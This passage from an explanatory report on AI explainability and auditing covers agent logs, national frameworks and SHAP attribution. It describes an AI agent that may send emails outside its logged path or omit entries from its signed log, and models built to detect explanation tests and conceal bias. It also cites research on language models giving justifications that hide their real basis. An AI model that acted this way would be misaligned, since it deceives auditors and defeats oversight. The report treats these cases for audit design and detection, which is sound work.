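| C | A delivery, a confirmation in the agent's chat window, and no matching grant in a complete server log | A violation, which contradicts the March claim |
| D | An email with no grant in the agent's log, from an hour for which the firm lost the server log | Undecidable for this email |
| E | Three emails in the agent's signed log, but four at the gateway | Undecidable for the fourth email |

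In state C, the agent logged that a user had confirmed the email in its chat window. The user may well have wanted to send it, but P-7 requires a grant from the server, and there was none. One such email contradicts the claim about the whole month. State D also has no record of a grant, but Zhao and colleagues hold that it would be wrong to report a violation, because the grant may have been in the lost log. The auditor should report the loss as a separate failure of record-keeping.

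State E is the most instructive for anyone offering "tamper-proof" logs. The agent's log is signed, and each entry contains a hash of the one before. The log passes verification, but it lists three emails and the gateway's record lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, or the log may have dropped an entry. A person may also have used the same account, so the auditor cannot be sure the agent sent the email.

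### Three conditions for support

Zhao and colleagues draw three conditions from the case. The first, coverage, requires evidence that rules out unrecorded violations, which normally takes a record that the agent does not write. Second, the approval must cover the action's details, here the recipient and the attachment, so a click on "yes" is not enough. Third, the log must be complete as well as intact, because a signature authenticates the entries the auditor receives but cannot reveal that the agent left one out.

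A short proof supports these conditions. A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one. In one possible history of March, the agent sent emails *a* and *b*, both with valid grants. In another, it also sent *c* without a grant and left it out of its log. The agent's log is the same in both histories, so a rule that reads only that log must return the same verdict on the claim that every email had a valid grant. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a sound rule must return "undecidable". If the gateway recorded *c*, its records would distinguish the two histories.

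The proof assumes that the agent and the team running it may omit actions but never invent them, and that independent records are accurate. The second assumption is demanding. In the email case, the firm's own identity team exports the grant log and its IT department exports the delivery log. These teams are independent of the agent and its operators but not of the firm, so an outside auditor might reasonably want a record from someone else. The conditions are also necessary but not sufficient. For example, a gateway would not help if the agent had another way to send email.

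There is a little experimental evidence for the third condition. Zhao and colleagues cite *Hearsay* (2026), a preprint in which Dai and colleagues planted 28 omissions and fabrications in records that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over those records flagged none of the 28, while a log kept outside the software flagged all of them. The email case is not experimental evidence, because Zhao and colleagues constructed its records for teaching, ran no agent and did not test whether auditors using the method reach correct verdicts. They propose testing this by planting known violations, deleting or altering records, and counting the right and wrong verdicts.

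The method would work for the bank too. Suppose the bank claims to have logged every refusal in March, and an outside company posts its refusal letters. If the company's records show 1,204 letters and the bank's log shows 1,203 refusals, matching them will find at least one letter with no log entry, which contradicts the claim. Matching in the other direction would find logged refusals for which nobody sent a letter. Both checks would miss a refusal that left neither a log entry nor a letter.

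This is a problem for prEN 18229-1, which Zhao and colleagues had not been able to read. Its definition of traceability refers to reconstructing what happened from logs that the AI system itself generated. If the bank also ran an unlogged copy of the network to screen tenants, those logs would misleadingly show a system that stayed within its intended purpose. The ISO/IEC draft allows a logging component outside the AI system, so a provider can arrange for an independent record, but the definition does not require one. Zhao and colleagues recommend that standards bodies ask for a named second writer for every class of consequential action.

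### Privacy, storage and trade secrets

More logging helps auditors, but each entry about a loan contains someone's income, debts and payment history. The European Parliament and Council confirmed in the July 2026 regulation that data-protection law applies to personal data handled under the Act. The six-month minimum does not apply where EU or national law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. A bank therefore has to justify both keeping detailed logs for years and deleting them.

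The ISO/IEC draft requires organisations to identify their privacy and security requirements, and to explain and justify the limits that privacy places on logging. It describes de-identification, which removes the link between the data and the person, as one possible step. But de-identification can defeat the purpose of the log. If a bank removes names and application numbers, an auditor can still compare refusal rates between districts but cannot find the entry for an applicant who complained.

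Zhao and colleagues do not address privacy in their method, except to recommend that the second record contain only the fields the decision rule needs. The email case suggests how this could work. The gateway stores a hash of each attachment, so the auditor can confirm that the agent sent the approved document without reading it. A hash would be less useful for loans. It could show that nobody had altered an application since March, but the auditor would need the original figures to rerun the application through the network.

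Storing logs costs little in lending but can be expensive elsewhere. Logging 2 kilobytes for each of a million applications takes the bank 2 gigabytes, while a single camera recording 4 megabits per second produces about 43 gigabytes a day. ISO/IEC acknowledge that logging adds cost and complexity and can slow a system down. For continuous data, their draft allows the logging frequency to vary, for example by increasing during a cyberattack. The provider must justify limits on memory, storage and processing power in the technical documentation. According to VDE's summary, only the logs needed for regulatory or legal purposes should go into long-term storage.

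Both kinds of record may reveal trade secrets. The technical documentation describes the vendor's design choices, and a large enough set of inputs and scores might let a competitor imitate the network. The Act does not require the vendor to publish either. Under Article 78 of the Council's text, authorities must protect trade secrets, including source code, and may request only the data they strictly need. According to VDE, the ISO/IEC draft requires other third parties to have permission to access the logs and to be able to guarantee that they will keep them secure and confidential, and delete them when they are no longer needed.

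## What do national frameworks outside the EU ask for?

Governments outside the EU have mostly dealt with explanations and records in separate documents, whose legal force varies widely. The United States has a voluntary framework for AI in general and a binding rule on credit refusals that dates from the 1970s. Canada has binding rules for its own federal departments. The UK publishes records of the tools its government uses, and Singapore gives companies free software for testing theirs. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, comes closest to the EU's approach. China's requirements are spread across a privacy law and several sets of rules for online services.

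### The NIST framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary and meant for organisations in every sector. Its characteristics of trustworthy AI include "explainable and interpretable" and, separately, "accountable and transparent". The framework's practical half, the Core, has four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), each broken down into outcomes for an organisation to achieve.

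Two of the "measure" outcomes directly concern explanation and accountability. Under MEASURE 2.9, "the AI model is explained, validated, and documented", and the organisation interprets the model's output in context. Under MEASURE 2.8, the organisation examines and documents the transparency and accountability risks it has already identified.

The phrase "is explained" does not specify who gives the explanation or who has to understand it. The bank with the neural network could plausibly claim to have achieved the outcome by writing a technical paper for its data scientists, training its loan officers or printing a leaflet for applicants. MEASURE 1.1 also calls for organisations to document any characteristics that they will not or cannot measure, so a note that the bank knows no way to measure how interpretable its network is would be in keeping with the framework. The note would be useful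 to an auditor but would not make the network easier to understand. MEASURE 1.3 calls for assessment by internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers, by independent assessors, or by both.

Phillips, Hahn and colleagues had already given NIST something more precise in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021):

- **Explanation.** The system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
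- **Meaningful.** The intended audience can understand the explanation.
- **Explanation accuracy.** The explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works.
- **Knowledge limits.** The system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

A program that printed "high debts" on each of the bank's refusals would meet the first principle, which does not require the reasons to be true. It would probably meet the second as well, since applicants understand the words. It would fail the third whenever the applicant's district had lowered the score more than the debts had. Under the fourth principle, a network trained only on salaried employees should flag an application from a fisherman with seasonal income instead of scoring it.

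The third principle is also separate from decision accuracy, because a network can correctly refuse people while the bank gives them the wrong reasons. But the principles are research and include no thresholds. A company can follow the 2023 framework without adopting them.

NIST is revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, none of which concerns explanation. On 9 December 2026, NIST released a draft of version 2.0 for public comment, titled SI Risk Management Framework (NIST, 2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term federal agencies have begun to use for AI since an executive order that autumn. The diagram published with the draft shows the same four functions.

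### Two drafts on documentation and testing

NIST has also been drafting more detailed texts. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) provides templates for describing datasets and models to the public. The text, also known as AI 300-1, is a "zero draft", meaning NIST will finish a first version and hand it to the US committee that works with ISO and IEC. If they take it up, it could become an international standard, but adoption would be voluntary either way.

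The model template has eight main fields, and only the first, which identifies the model, is required. The governance field is recommended, and the other six, which include design, training and evaluation, are optional. A document containing only "Consumer credit network, version 3.2" and the bank's name might therefore fully conform.

An annex contains a fuller "default profile" with dozens of subfields. One of them, "Explainability and Interpretability", covers any efforts to ensure that people can understand the model's outputs and reason about how they might have been different. This subfield and the one for third-party evaluations are optional. Several other fields are recommended, but a developer can leave them empty and still validly claim conformity.

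Two assessors would seldom disagree about whether a document conforms to this draft, mainly because there is little to check. They could confirm that the bank had filled in the right fields without learning whether the entries were true. The draft recommends but does not require that documentation be factual and based on evidence.

The draft does let anyone write a stricter profile for a particular area of use, which may make optional fields mandatory. A banking regulator could write a profile for lending that requires the explainability subfield and specifies its contents. A certification scheme could likewise require fields that the draft only recommends.

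A larger gap is that the draft covers datasets and models but not whole AI systems. Amironesei and Dunietz count only the architecture and parameters as the model, so it would not include the bank's cutoff of 70, its logs or the program that prints reasons. NIST says it left out whole systems because documentation practices for them are less mature. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, had asked for clearer guidance on whole systems in its comments on an earlier outline, according to CADE Project's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. Zhao and colleagues show why this matters for audits. If a company claims that the AI agent it is running is the one it documented, an auditor cannot check the claim from the model's documentation alone, because the company may have changed the approval step or the tools the agent can use.

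The other draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, 2026), describes a four-stage method for an organisation to design its own assessment ("TEVV" stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). The assessment consists of "events" and "tools", which produce data on "blocks" related to whatever the organisation wants to measure. The bank might want to know whether its loan officers understand a score. It could hold a session in which they review 50 old applications (the event) and give them a questionnaire about what each score meant (the tool).

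The method is meant to be this flexible, and it would make explanations easier to test than they are under MEASURE 2.9 alone. But another bank could follow the same method and ask its officers only whether they felt confident, and its results would not be comparable with the first bank's. Zhao and colleagues quote the draft's warning that benchmarks "often measure proxies contained in datasets", and officers' confidence is a poor proxy for their understanding. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October 2026.

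### What federal agencies ask of themselves and their suppliers

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which sets policy for US federal agencies, issued a memorandum on their use of AI. Its minimum practices apply to "high-impact" systems, those whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, and offer the people it affects human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. The practices do not include explaining individual decisions, whereas the 2024 memorandum that this one replaced encouraged agencies to explain adverse ones.

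A companion memorandum covers purchasing, and in December 2025 the Office added requirements for large language models. Agencies are to obtain an acceptable-use policy, a model card or similar summary, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. The requirements implement an executive order on truthful and ideologically neutral AI. A supplier could meet them with a good description of how it trained its model to avoid political bias, but the agency would still not know why the model flagged a particular benefit claim as suspicious.

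### Reasons for refusing credit

US credit law is much more specific. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant of the right to request them. Under Regulation B, it is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, so a letter reading "Our system gave you 58 points, and we refuse applications below 70" would not comply.

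The official commentary on Regulation B also requires faithfulness, without using the word. The lender's stated reasons must accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored, and may not leave out a principal reason. A letter that mentioned the debts but not the larger deduction for the district would break the rule. The American rule is closer here to the EU Court of Justice's "actually applied" standard than to ISO/IEC TS 6254.

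The lender still has some choice in how it identifies the principal reasons. The commentary accepts several methods, including comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who just passed, or with the average among all applicants.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
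| Length of employment | 10 | 24 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| Debts | 8 | 15 | 7 | 25 | 17 |

The main reason is employment under the first method and debts under the second. A lender that listed both factors would comply under either method. Once the lender has recorded its method, two assessors with the same data would find the same shortfalls. Most of the texts on explainability do not allow assessments this consistent.

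The commentary's calculation assumes that each factor has its own points, as on a scorecard. A neural network doesn't assign points to each factor, so the bank first has to estimate how much each input contributed. The calculation then depends on that estimate, which someone else may dispute.

Regulation B also requires lenders to keep the application, the information they used to evaluate it, and the statement of reasons, generally for 25 months after notifying the applicant. The EU's minimum for keeping logs is six months.

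### What bank examiners look for

A second set of American texts concerns "model risk", the danger of losses from a wrong or misused model. From 2011, the main text was a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7. Under it, documentation was meant to be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it works, its limitations and its main assumptions. An assessor could test this directly by giving the documentation to a competent outsider and asking them to explain the model.

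The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced that letter on 17 April. Three agencies issued the guidance together, and the Federal Reserve expects it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, describes the approach as risk-based in its accompanying bulletin. The bulletin also rescinded the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

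The new guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". An opinion piece in American Banker objects that this leaves bankers to resolve many of their concerns themselves. The bank's scoring network is neither generative nor agentic, so the guidance applies to it. If the bank added a language model to read applicants' letters and recommend decisions, the guidance would not cover that model.

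The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). One of the framework's sixteen components is "Documentation & Auditability", which the OCC groups with testing, vendor risk and internal audit under "assurance", meaning evidence that a bank's controls still work. The OCC suggests that banks classify a system by its potential consequences, the power they give it and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple program that can move money may therefore need stronger controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos.

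Under that approach, a network would not be placed in a higher class solely because it is hard to interpret. The framework also creates no new duties, so a bank cannot breach it, although an examiner can ask about auditability. It does not establish supervisory expectations for banks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

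### Canada's directive

Canada's Treasury Board issued its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019 and has amended it several times. It binds most federal departments when they use an automated system to make administrative decisions or to help officials make them. It does not apply to private companies such as banks, but a department that used a neural network to decide on small-business grants would have to comply.

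Before using the network, the department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result. This is a questionnaire about the system, the decision and the people it affects. The answers add up to an impact score, and the score's share of the maximum determines the level:

| Share of maximum score | Impact level |
|---|---|
| Up to 25% | I |
| 26–50% | II |
| 51–75% | III |
| 76–100% | IV |

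The duty to explain grows with the level. Under the scale that the Treasury Board set in 2019, a department at level I could explain its common results on a web page. At level II it had to explain a refusal if the person asked, and at levels III and IV it had to send the explanation with the refusal. Amendments in 2023 listed what an explanation should contain:

- the role of the system in the decision;
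- the training data and the client's data, with their sources;
- the criteria the system applied to the client's data;
- the output, with whatever the client needs to interpret it;
- the justification for the decision, including the principal factors behind it.

This is far more specific than MEASURE 2.9. An explanation such as "We refused your grant because your firm has traded for less than two years" includes a factor that an assessor can compare with the file. The list also separates the output from the justification, so a department cannot treat the score as the whole reason.

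Departments score themselves, which is the weak point. Part of the questionnaire covers safeguards, such as whether the system keeps an audit trail of its decisions and can produce reasons when required. If a department earns at least 80% of the available points for safeguards, the tool reduces the system's impact score by 15%. A system at 55% of the maximum would then fall from level III, where a human must make the final decision, to level II, where the system may decide alone. An optimistic answer about the audit trail could therefore remove the requirement for a human decision. Publication gives outsiders a chance to notice such answers, and the directive requires peer review from level II upwards.

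The directive also requires a department that buys proprietary software to keep the right to access and test it when needed for an audit, investigation or court case. The department must also be able to let outside parties review the software. These rights belong in the purchase contract, since a vendor may refuse once a dispute has begun.

### The UK's principles and transparency records

In a 2023 white paper, the UK government set out five principles for regulators, including "appropriate transparency and explainability" and contestability and redress. The principles have no statutory force, and each regulator decides how they apply in its field. For example, a financial regulator could expect a bank to give reasons for its decisions, while a machinery regulator might ask only for warnings.

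Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central government departments must publish a record for each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts directly with the public. This requirement is government policy, not statute, and has exemptions, for example for security. Each record starts with a short description for general readers. A more technical second part covers who is responsible for the tool, how it fits into the decision, what role humans have, what data it uses and what risks the department has identified.

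A record describes a tool to the general public. A citizen can learn from it that a department uses a model to sort applications and that an official reviews the results, but not why the model ranked a particular application last.

An assessor can easily check whether a record exists, but can only notice that one is missing if they already know about the tool. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found that departments had published only 33 records by January 2025. Without a complete list of the tools in use, nobody could say what share of them had records.

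For individual decisions, people in the UK have to rely on data-protection law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the rules on significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. An organisation that makes such a decision must give the person information about it and enable them to comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The rules apply to private lenders as well as government departments.

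### Singapore's test software

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched AI Verify in 2022 and released it as open-source software the following year. Companies use it voluntarily to check their systems against eleven principles, including transparency, explainability and accountability. For most of these principles, the company answers questions about its processes and supplies evidence, such as a written policy. For fairness, robustness and explainability, the software also runs technical tests on the model.

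The explainability test estimates how much each input contributed to the output. A common method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value from game theory. It adds an applicant's characteristics one at a time, records how the score changes, and averages each characteristic's changes over every possible order.

Suppose a typical applicant scores 93. With only the penalised district, the score is 73, and with only the high debts it is 83. With both it is 58. If the software adds the district first, the district accounts for 20 points and the debts for the remaining 15. If it adds the debts first, they account for 10 points and the district for 25. The averages are 22.5 points for the district and 12.5 for the debts, which add up to the full difference of 35.

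This gives the bank and an auditor a number to discuss, and a second tester with the same model, data and settings should get nearly the same number. It is disputed whether such numbers accurately describe why a model produces its outputs. AI Verify also sets no pass mark for explainability. The report would show that the district had the largest influence, and the bank would decide whether that was acceptable and whom to tell. A company can run the software itself on its own premises, so a published report may not come from an independent tester.

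### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's Act puts its main duties on "high-impact" AI, a category that includes loan screening and recruitment. Under Article 34, the businesses responsible must manage risks, provide for human supervision and keep records of what they did to make the system safe and reliable. They must also prepare and carry out a plan to explain, as far as is technically feasible, the system's final result, the main criteria behind that result and, in outline, the data used to develop the system.

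An assessor could check whether the plan covers all three. "Technically feasible" raises the same difficulty as the feasibility condition in the OECD's principles. The law first requires a plan, and a company might faithfully carry out a poor one.

The Act also distinguishes the users of an AI product from the people its results affect. If a bank buys a scoring system, the bank may be the user and the applicant only an affected person. Under Article 3, affected people should be able to obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria, as far as is technically and reasonably possible. This is a general principle, and the Act sets no fine for violating it.

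The fines are modest, at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000). They apply to failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a required local representative, or ignoring an order from the Ministry of Science and ICT. A company with no plan for explanations would therefore risk a fine only if it disobeyed an order to correct this. The government also announced that it would wait at least a year before imposing fines.

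South Korea's older laws may help a refused applicant more. Its Personal Information Protection Act lets people request an explanation of fully automated decisions, and its credit-information law gives them a similar right for automated credit assessments.

### China's rules

China's most direct duty to explain is in Article 24 of its Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021. When an automated decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, that person can demand an explanation from the organisation responsible and can refuse a decision made solely by automated means. The organisation must also assess the effects on personal information beforehand and keep the assessment for at least three years. The law does not list what an explanation must contain, so a Chinese bank has more freedom in what it explains than a Canadian government department does.

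China's rules for online services require providers to disclose more to the authorities than to users. Since March 2022, providers of recommendation algorithms have had to publish the basic principles, purposes and main workings of their services. Those able to influence public opinion must also file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Under rules for generative AI that took effect in August 2023, providers must explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities when asked during an inspection.

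The labelling rules of September 2025 normally require providers to label AI-generated content. If a user asks for a version without a visible label, the provider may supply it under certain conditions but must keep the relevant logs for at least six months.

Chinese technical documents also show that a government can set pass marks. A 2024 document on the security of generative AI services calls for testers to ask a model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The test covers prohibited content, and the document sets no comparable score for how well a person understands an explanation.

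### Decisions and qualities

| Document | Force | What to explain | To whom | What to record | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: NIST framework | Voluntary | The model, and its output in context | Not specified | Tests, metrics and risks | The organisation, with people who did not build the system |
| US: AI 300-1 draft | Voluntary | Optional entry on explainability | The public | The identity of the model or dataset | Whoever attests conformity |
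| US: credit law | Binding on lenders | Specific principal reasons for a refusal | The applicant | Application and reasons, generally for 25 months | Regulators and courts |
| Canada: directive | Binding on most federal departments | The decision and its principal factors | The person refused | Impact assessment and decisions | The department, peer reviewers and the Treasury Board's staff |
| UK: transparency standard | Mandatory policy for central government | The tool and its role in decisions | The public | A published record for each tool | Departments and the central digital team |
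| Singapore: AI Verify | Voluntary | How inputs influence outputs | Whoever receives the report | Test results and evidence of processes | The company or a tester it hires |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Binding | Results, main criteria and an overview of the data, as far as feasible | Users; affected people as a general principle | Documents on safety and reliability | Ministry of Science and ICT |
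| China: personal information law | Binding | A decision with a major effect on someone | That person, on request | Impact assessment, for three years | Cyberspace Administration and other authorities |

The clearest duties specify which decision must be explained and to whom. To check compliance with US credit law, an assessor can take 100 refusal letters and count how many give a specific reason. An assessor can check a Canadian department the same way. This check does not work for the NIST framework, which treats "explainable and interpretable" as a quality of a system and does not specify who must understand the system or when. The United States has both kinds of rule, so the contrast between Canada and NIST does not really reflect a difference in national style.

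A voluntary framework for every sector can hardly be as specific as a rule on loans, but people may assume that following it proves more than it does. NTIA's *Role of Standards* (2024), a chapter of a report on AI accountability by a US Commerce Department agency, warns that guidelines "do not constitute compliance regimes". If a standard offers ways to measure a risk but sets no limit, the public cannot assume that a company following it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. NTIA concludes that separate legal or regulatory requirements have to set the norms. Congress and regulators had already set such requirements for explaining credit refusals decades before NIST published its framework.

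Rules about single decisions still leave room for disagreement. Two assessors may agree that a Canadian letter lists the principal factors but disagree about whether it is "meaningful" to the person who received it. Such rules can also miss problems that appear only across many decisions. If a bank refused twice as many people in one district as elsewhere, every refused applicant there might receive an accurate letter that mentions the district, but none of them could tell that the bank refused more people there. Someone has to examine the whole system and its records to find that pattern, and NIST's framework encourages this kind of testing but does not require it.

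## Can interpretability be measured?

Researchers can measure parts of interpretability, but no single test covers all of it. The main properties to measure are faithfulness, stability, simplicity and how well people can predict the model's behavior. A false explanation can do well on the last three, and the tests for faithfulness also have problems.

### What the four measures miss

Researchers usually test an explanation's faithfulness by removing the inputs it names as important and checking whether the output changes. If a bank cites an applicant's debts as the reason for a refusal, it can replace them with a typical figure and rerun the application. A much higher score supports the explanation, while an unchanged score counts against it.

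This test can fail when two inputs contain the same information. Suppose a model scores applicants by the higher of two inputs, the income on their payslips and the deposits into their bank account, both on a scale from 0 to 1. An applicant with 1 on both scores 1. Setting either input to 0 leaves the score at 1, so neither appears to matter, even though setting both to 0 lowers the score to 0.

Removing an input can also create a case unlike anything in the training data, such as an applicant with a full salary and no deposits. The model's response to that case may not reflect how it treats real applicants. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) cites a 2021 paper by Hooker and colleagues that describes this problem for tests that shuffle an input's values between cases.

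An explanation is stable if it stays much the same when someone reruns the explanation program, changes the application slightly or retrains the model. These are three separate tests, and a program that prints "high debts" on every refusal passes them all. Caraker and colleagues give the similar example of a method that assigns every input the same importance.

Simplicity is the easiest aspect of interpretability to measure, because two assessors can count the factors in a loan refusal letter and get the same number. But a letter that gives only "high debts" as the reason is about as simple as an explanation can be, whether or not that was the real reason.

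The remaining measure, which ISO/IEC TS 6254 calls behavioural accuracy, is how well people can predict the model's outputs from the explanation. An explanation that gives a false reason can pass this test too, as the earlier example of the penalised district showed.

### How SHAP divides up a score

A feature-attribution method gives each input, or "feature", a number for how much it contributed to an output. The best-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. It is based on the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide winnings among players who have cooperated in a game.

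Let *N* be the set of all *n* inputs, and let *v*(*S*) be the model's output when only the inputs in the set *S* are available. The contribution of input *j* is

φ(*j*) = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *j*. The second bracket is the change in the output when *j* joins the inputs in *S*. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those inputs come before *j*. The earlier calculation that gave the district 22.5 points and the debts 12.5 is this formula with two inputs.

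SHAP works better than the removal test for the model that uses the higher of two inputs. Whichever input comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.5 when averaged over both orders.

The contributions always add up to the difference between the output and a baseline output. Checking this sum is useful for catching arithmetic errors, but it does not show that the total is divided correctly among the inputs. Swapping the figures for the district and the debts, for example, would still give a total of 35.

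SHAP needs a baseline because most models cannot run with an input missing. It replaces the missing input with a substitute value, for example from a typical applicant, and the choice of value can change the explanation. An income of 0.7 counts in an applicant's favour if the baseline is the average of 0.6 among all applicants, but against them if it is the average of 0.8 among those who narrowly passed. Two assessors therefore have to agree on a baseline before they can compare their results. The commentary on US credit law leaves a similar choice to the lender.

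### Two models with opposite explanations

Suppose the bank trains two simple models on payslip income (*x*₁) and deposits (*x*₂). For nearly every applicant the two inputs are almost identical.

- Model A: score = 0.8*x*₁ + 0.2*x*₂
- Model B: score = 0.2*x*₁ + 0.8*x*₂

An applicant has 1 on both inputs, and the baseline is 0 on both. Because each model only adds its inputs, the order in which SHAP introduces them makes no difference.

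| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline score | 0 | 0 |
| Contribution of payslip income | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Contribution of deposits | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Predicted score | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The models make the same prediction, but payslip income comes first in one explanation and second in the other. The removal test confirms that both explanations are correct, since setting payslip income to 0 lowers the score to 0.2 in model A but only to 0.8 in model B.

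The bank would have trouble choosing between the models on accuracy. An applicant with 0.70 for payslips and 0.72 for deposits scores 0.704 under model A and 0.716 under model B. A loan officer who believed that payslips mattered most would predict both models' scores about equally well, so a test of predictability could not be used to tell which explanation belonged to which model.

The difference still matters for unusual applicants. Someone with 1 on payslips and 0 in deposits, perhaps because their salary goes into a relative's account, scores 0.8 under model A and 0.2 under model B. With a cutoff of 0.7, they would get the loan only under model A.

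### Why no ranking can have all three properties

Caraker and colleagues proved that this conflict is unavoidable under certain conditions. Their theorem is about rankings of inputs by overall importance, and it uses three definitions:

- A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it places one input above another whenever the attribution method gives the first a larger value in that model.
- It is *stable* if it is the same for every model that the training might produce.
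- It is *complete* if it puts every pair of inputs in order, without ties.

The theorem assumes that training can produce two models that rank a pair of inputs in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

Models A and B illustrate the proof. A complete ranking must put either payslip income or deposits first. If a stable ranking puts payslip income first, it keeps that order for model B, where deposits have the larger value, so it is not faithful to model B. A stable ranking that puts deposits first is unfaithful to model A for the same reason. Caraker and colleagues also checked the proof by computer.

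Correlation between inputs makes the assumption more likely to hold, although the argument itself does not use correlation. When two inputs are nearly interchangeable, chance events in training can determine which one the model relies on. If their roles in the data are perfectly symmetrical and the training method treats them alike, each is equally likely to come first.

The paper's subtitle, which says that no ranking has all three properties "under collinearity" (strong correlation), is therefore too broad. The order of two inputs becomes unstable only if they are similar in importance as well as correlated. In Caraker and colleagues' own test on 32,581 Lending Club loans, applicants' age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much in the models, and their order stayed stable throughout.

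"Faithful" also has a narrower meaning here than in ISO/IEC TS 6254. A ranking counts as faithful if it matches the attribution method's numbers, even if those numbers describe the model badly.

The conditions seem to be common in practice. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets and looked for pairs of correlated inputs whose order differed in more than 10% of the models. They found at least one in 52 of the datasets (68%). They also trained 25 models in a simulation of 10,000 loan applications with several related types of income. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on which model the lender consulted.

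### What the theorem leaves possible

A bank can give up any one of the three properties. If it gives up stability, it reports the ranking for the model it uses and accepts that the order may change after retraining. If it gives up completeness, it can report payslip income and deposits as a tie, or as a group with a joint contribution of 1.0, which is correct for both models A and B. If it gives up faithfulness, it always ranks payslip income first, which is hard to defend when the bank is using model B.

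Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the SHAP values of many retrained models, a method they call DASH. For models A and B, the average is 0.5 for each input. In simulated data, averaging over 25 models reduced reversals to below 1%. But on a standard breast cancer dataset, the order of two measures of tumour size still reversed about 30% of the time with 25 models. Caraker and colleagues report no reversals with 50 models, but they had trained only 50 in total, so they were probably comparing an average with itself. By their formula, this pair would need about 120 models.

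Averaging is also a doubtful remedy for refusal letters. Caraker and colleagues suggest that a lender could describe two tied factors as "jointly the primary risk factors". But US credit law requires lenders to disclose the factors they actually scored, and the EU Court of Justice requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied". If the bank used model A, payslip income counted four times as much as deposits, and the average mostly describes models that never scored the applicant. Averaging is better suited to showing which inputs models of this kind tend to rely on.

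An auditor usually examines one deployed model, and the theorem does not prevent two auditors from agreeing about it. Caraker and colleagues also tested this situation by keeping one neural network fixed and running a sampling version of SHAP 20 times, each time with 50 randomly chosen background cases. The order was unstable for 11% of the 435 pairs of inputs, and for only 4% with 200 background cases. When they retrained the network instead, the order was unstable for 87% of the pairs. Two auditors who use enough background cases on the same model should therefore mostly get the same order, though this evidence comes from one dataset and one network.

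### Disagreement and deception in a single model

Earlier research had found that explanations of a single model can conflict. In 2018, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola showed that LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction, can explain the same prediction differently each time it runs. Krishna and colleagues described a broader "disagreement problem" in 2022, in which different methods explain the same model differently. In 2024, Huang and Marques-Silva showed that even without sampling, SHAP can rank the importance of inputs incorrectly in some models with yes-or-no inputs.

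A developer can also make an explanation misleading on purpose. LIME and SHAP both test a model on artificial cases, and in 2020 Slack and colleagues built biased models that could recognise such cases and behave harmlessly on them, so the explanations did not reveal the bias. If an auditor runs SHAP on a vendor's network and finds that the applicant's district has no influence, the auditor would have to consider whether the network was built to hide it, particularly if the vendor knew which method the auditor would use. Comparing pairs of realistic applications from different districts would be a useful second check.

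### When a language model explains itself

Language models can give reasons for their answers in ordinary sentences, but these reasons are also model output and may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) summarises two early results. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models often gave answers based on stereotypes and then justified them without mentioning the stereotype. Lanham and colleagues tested whether models' answers depended on their written reasoning. The dependence varied by task and was often weaker in larger models.

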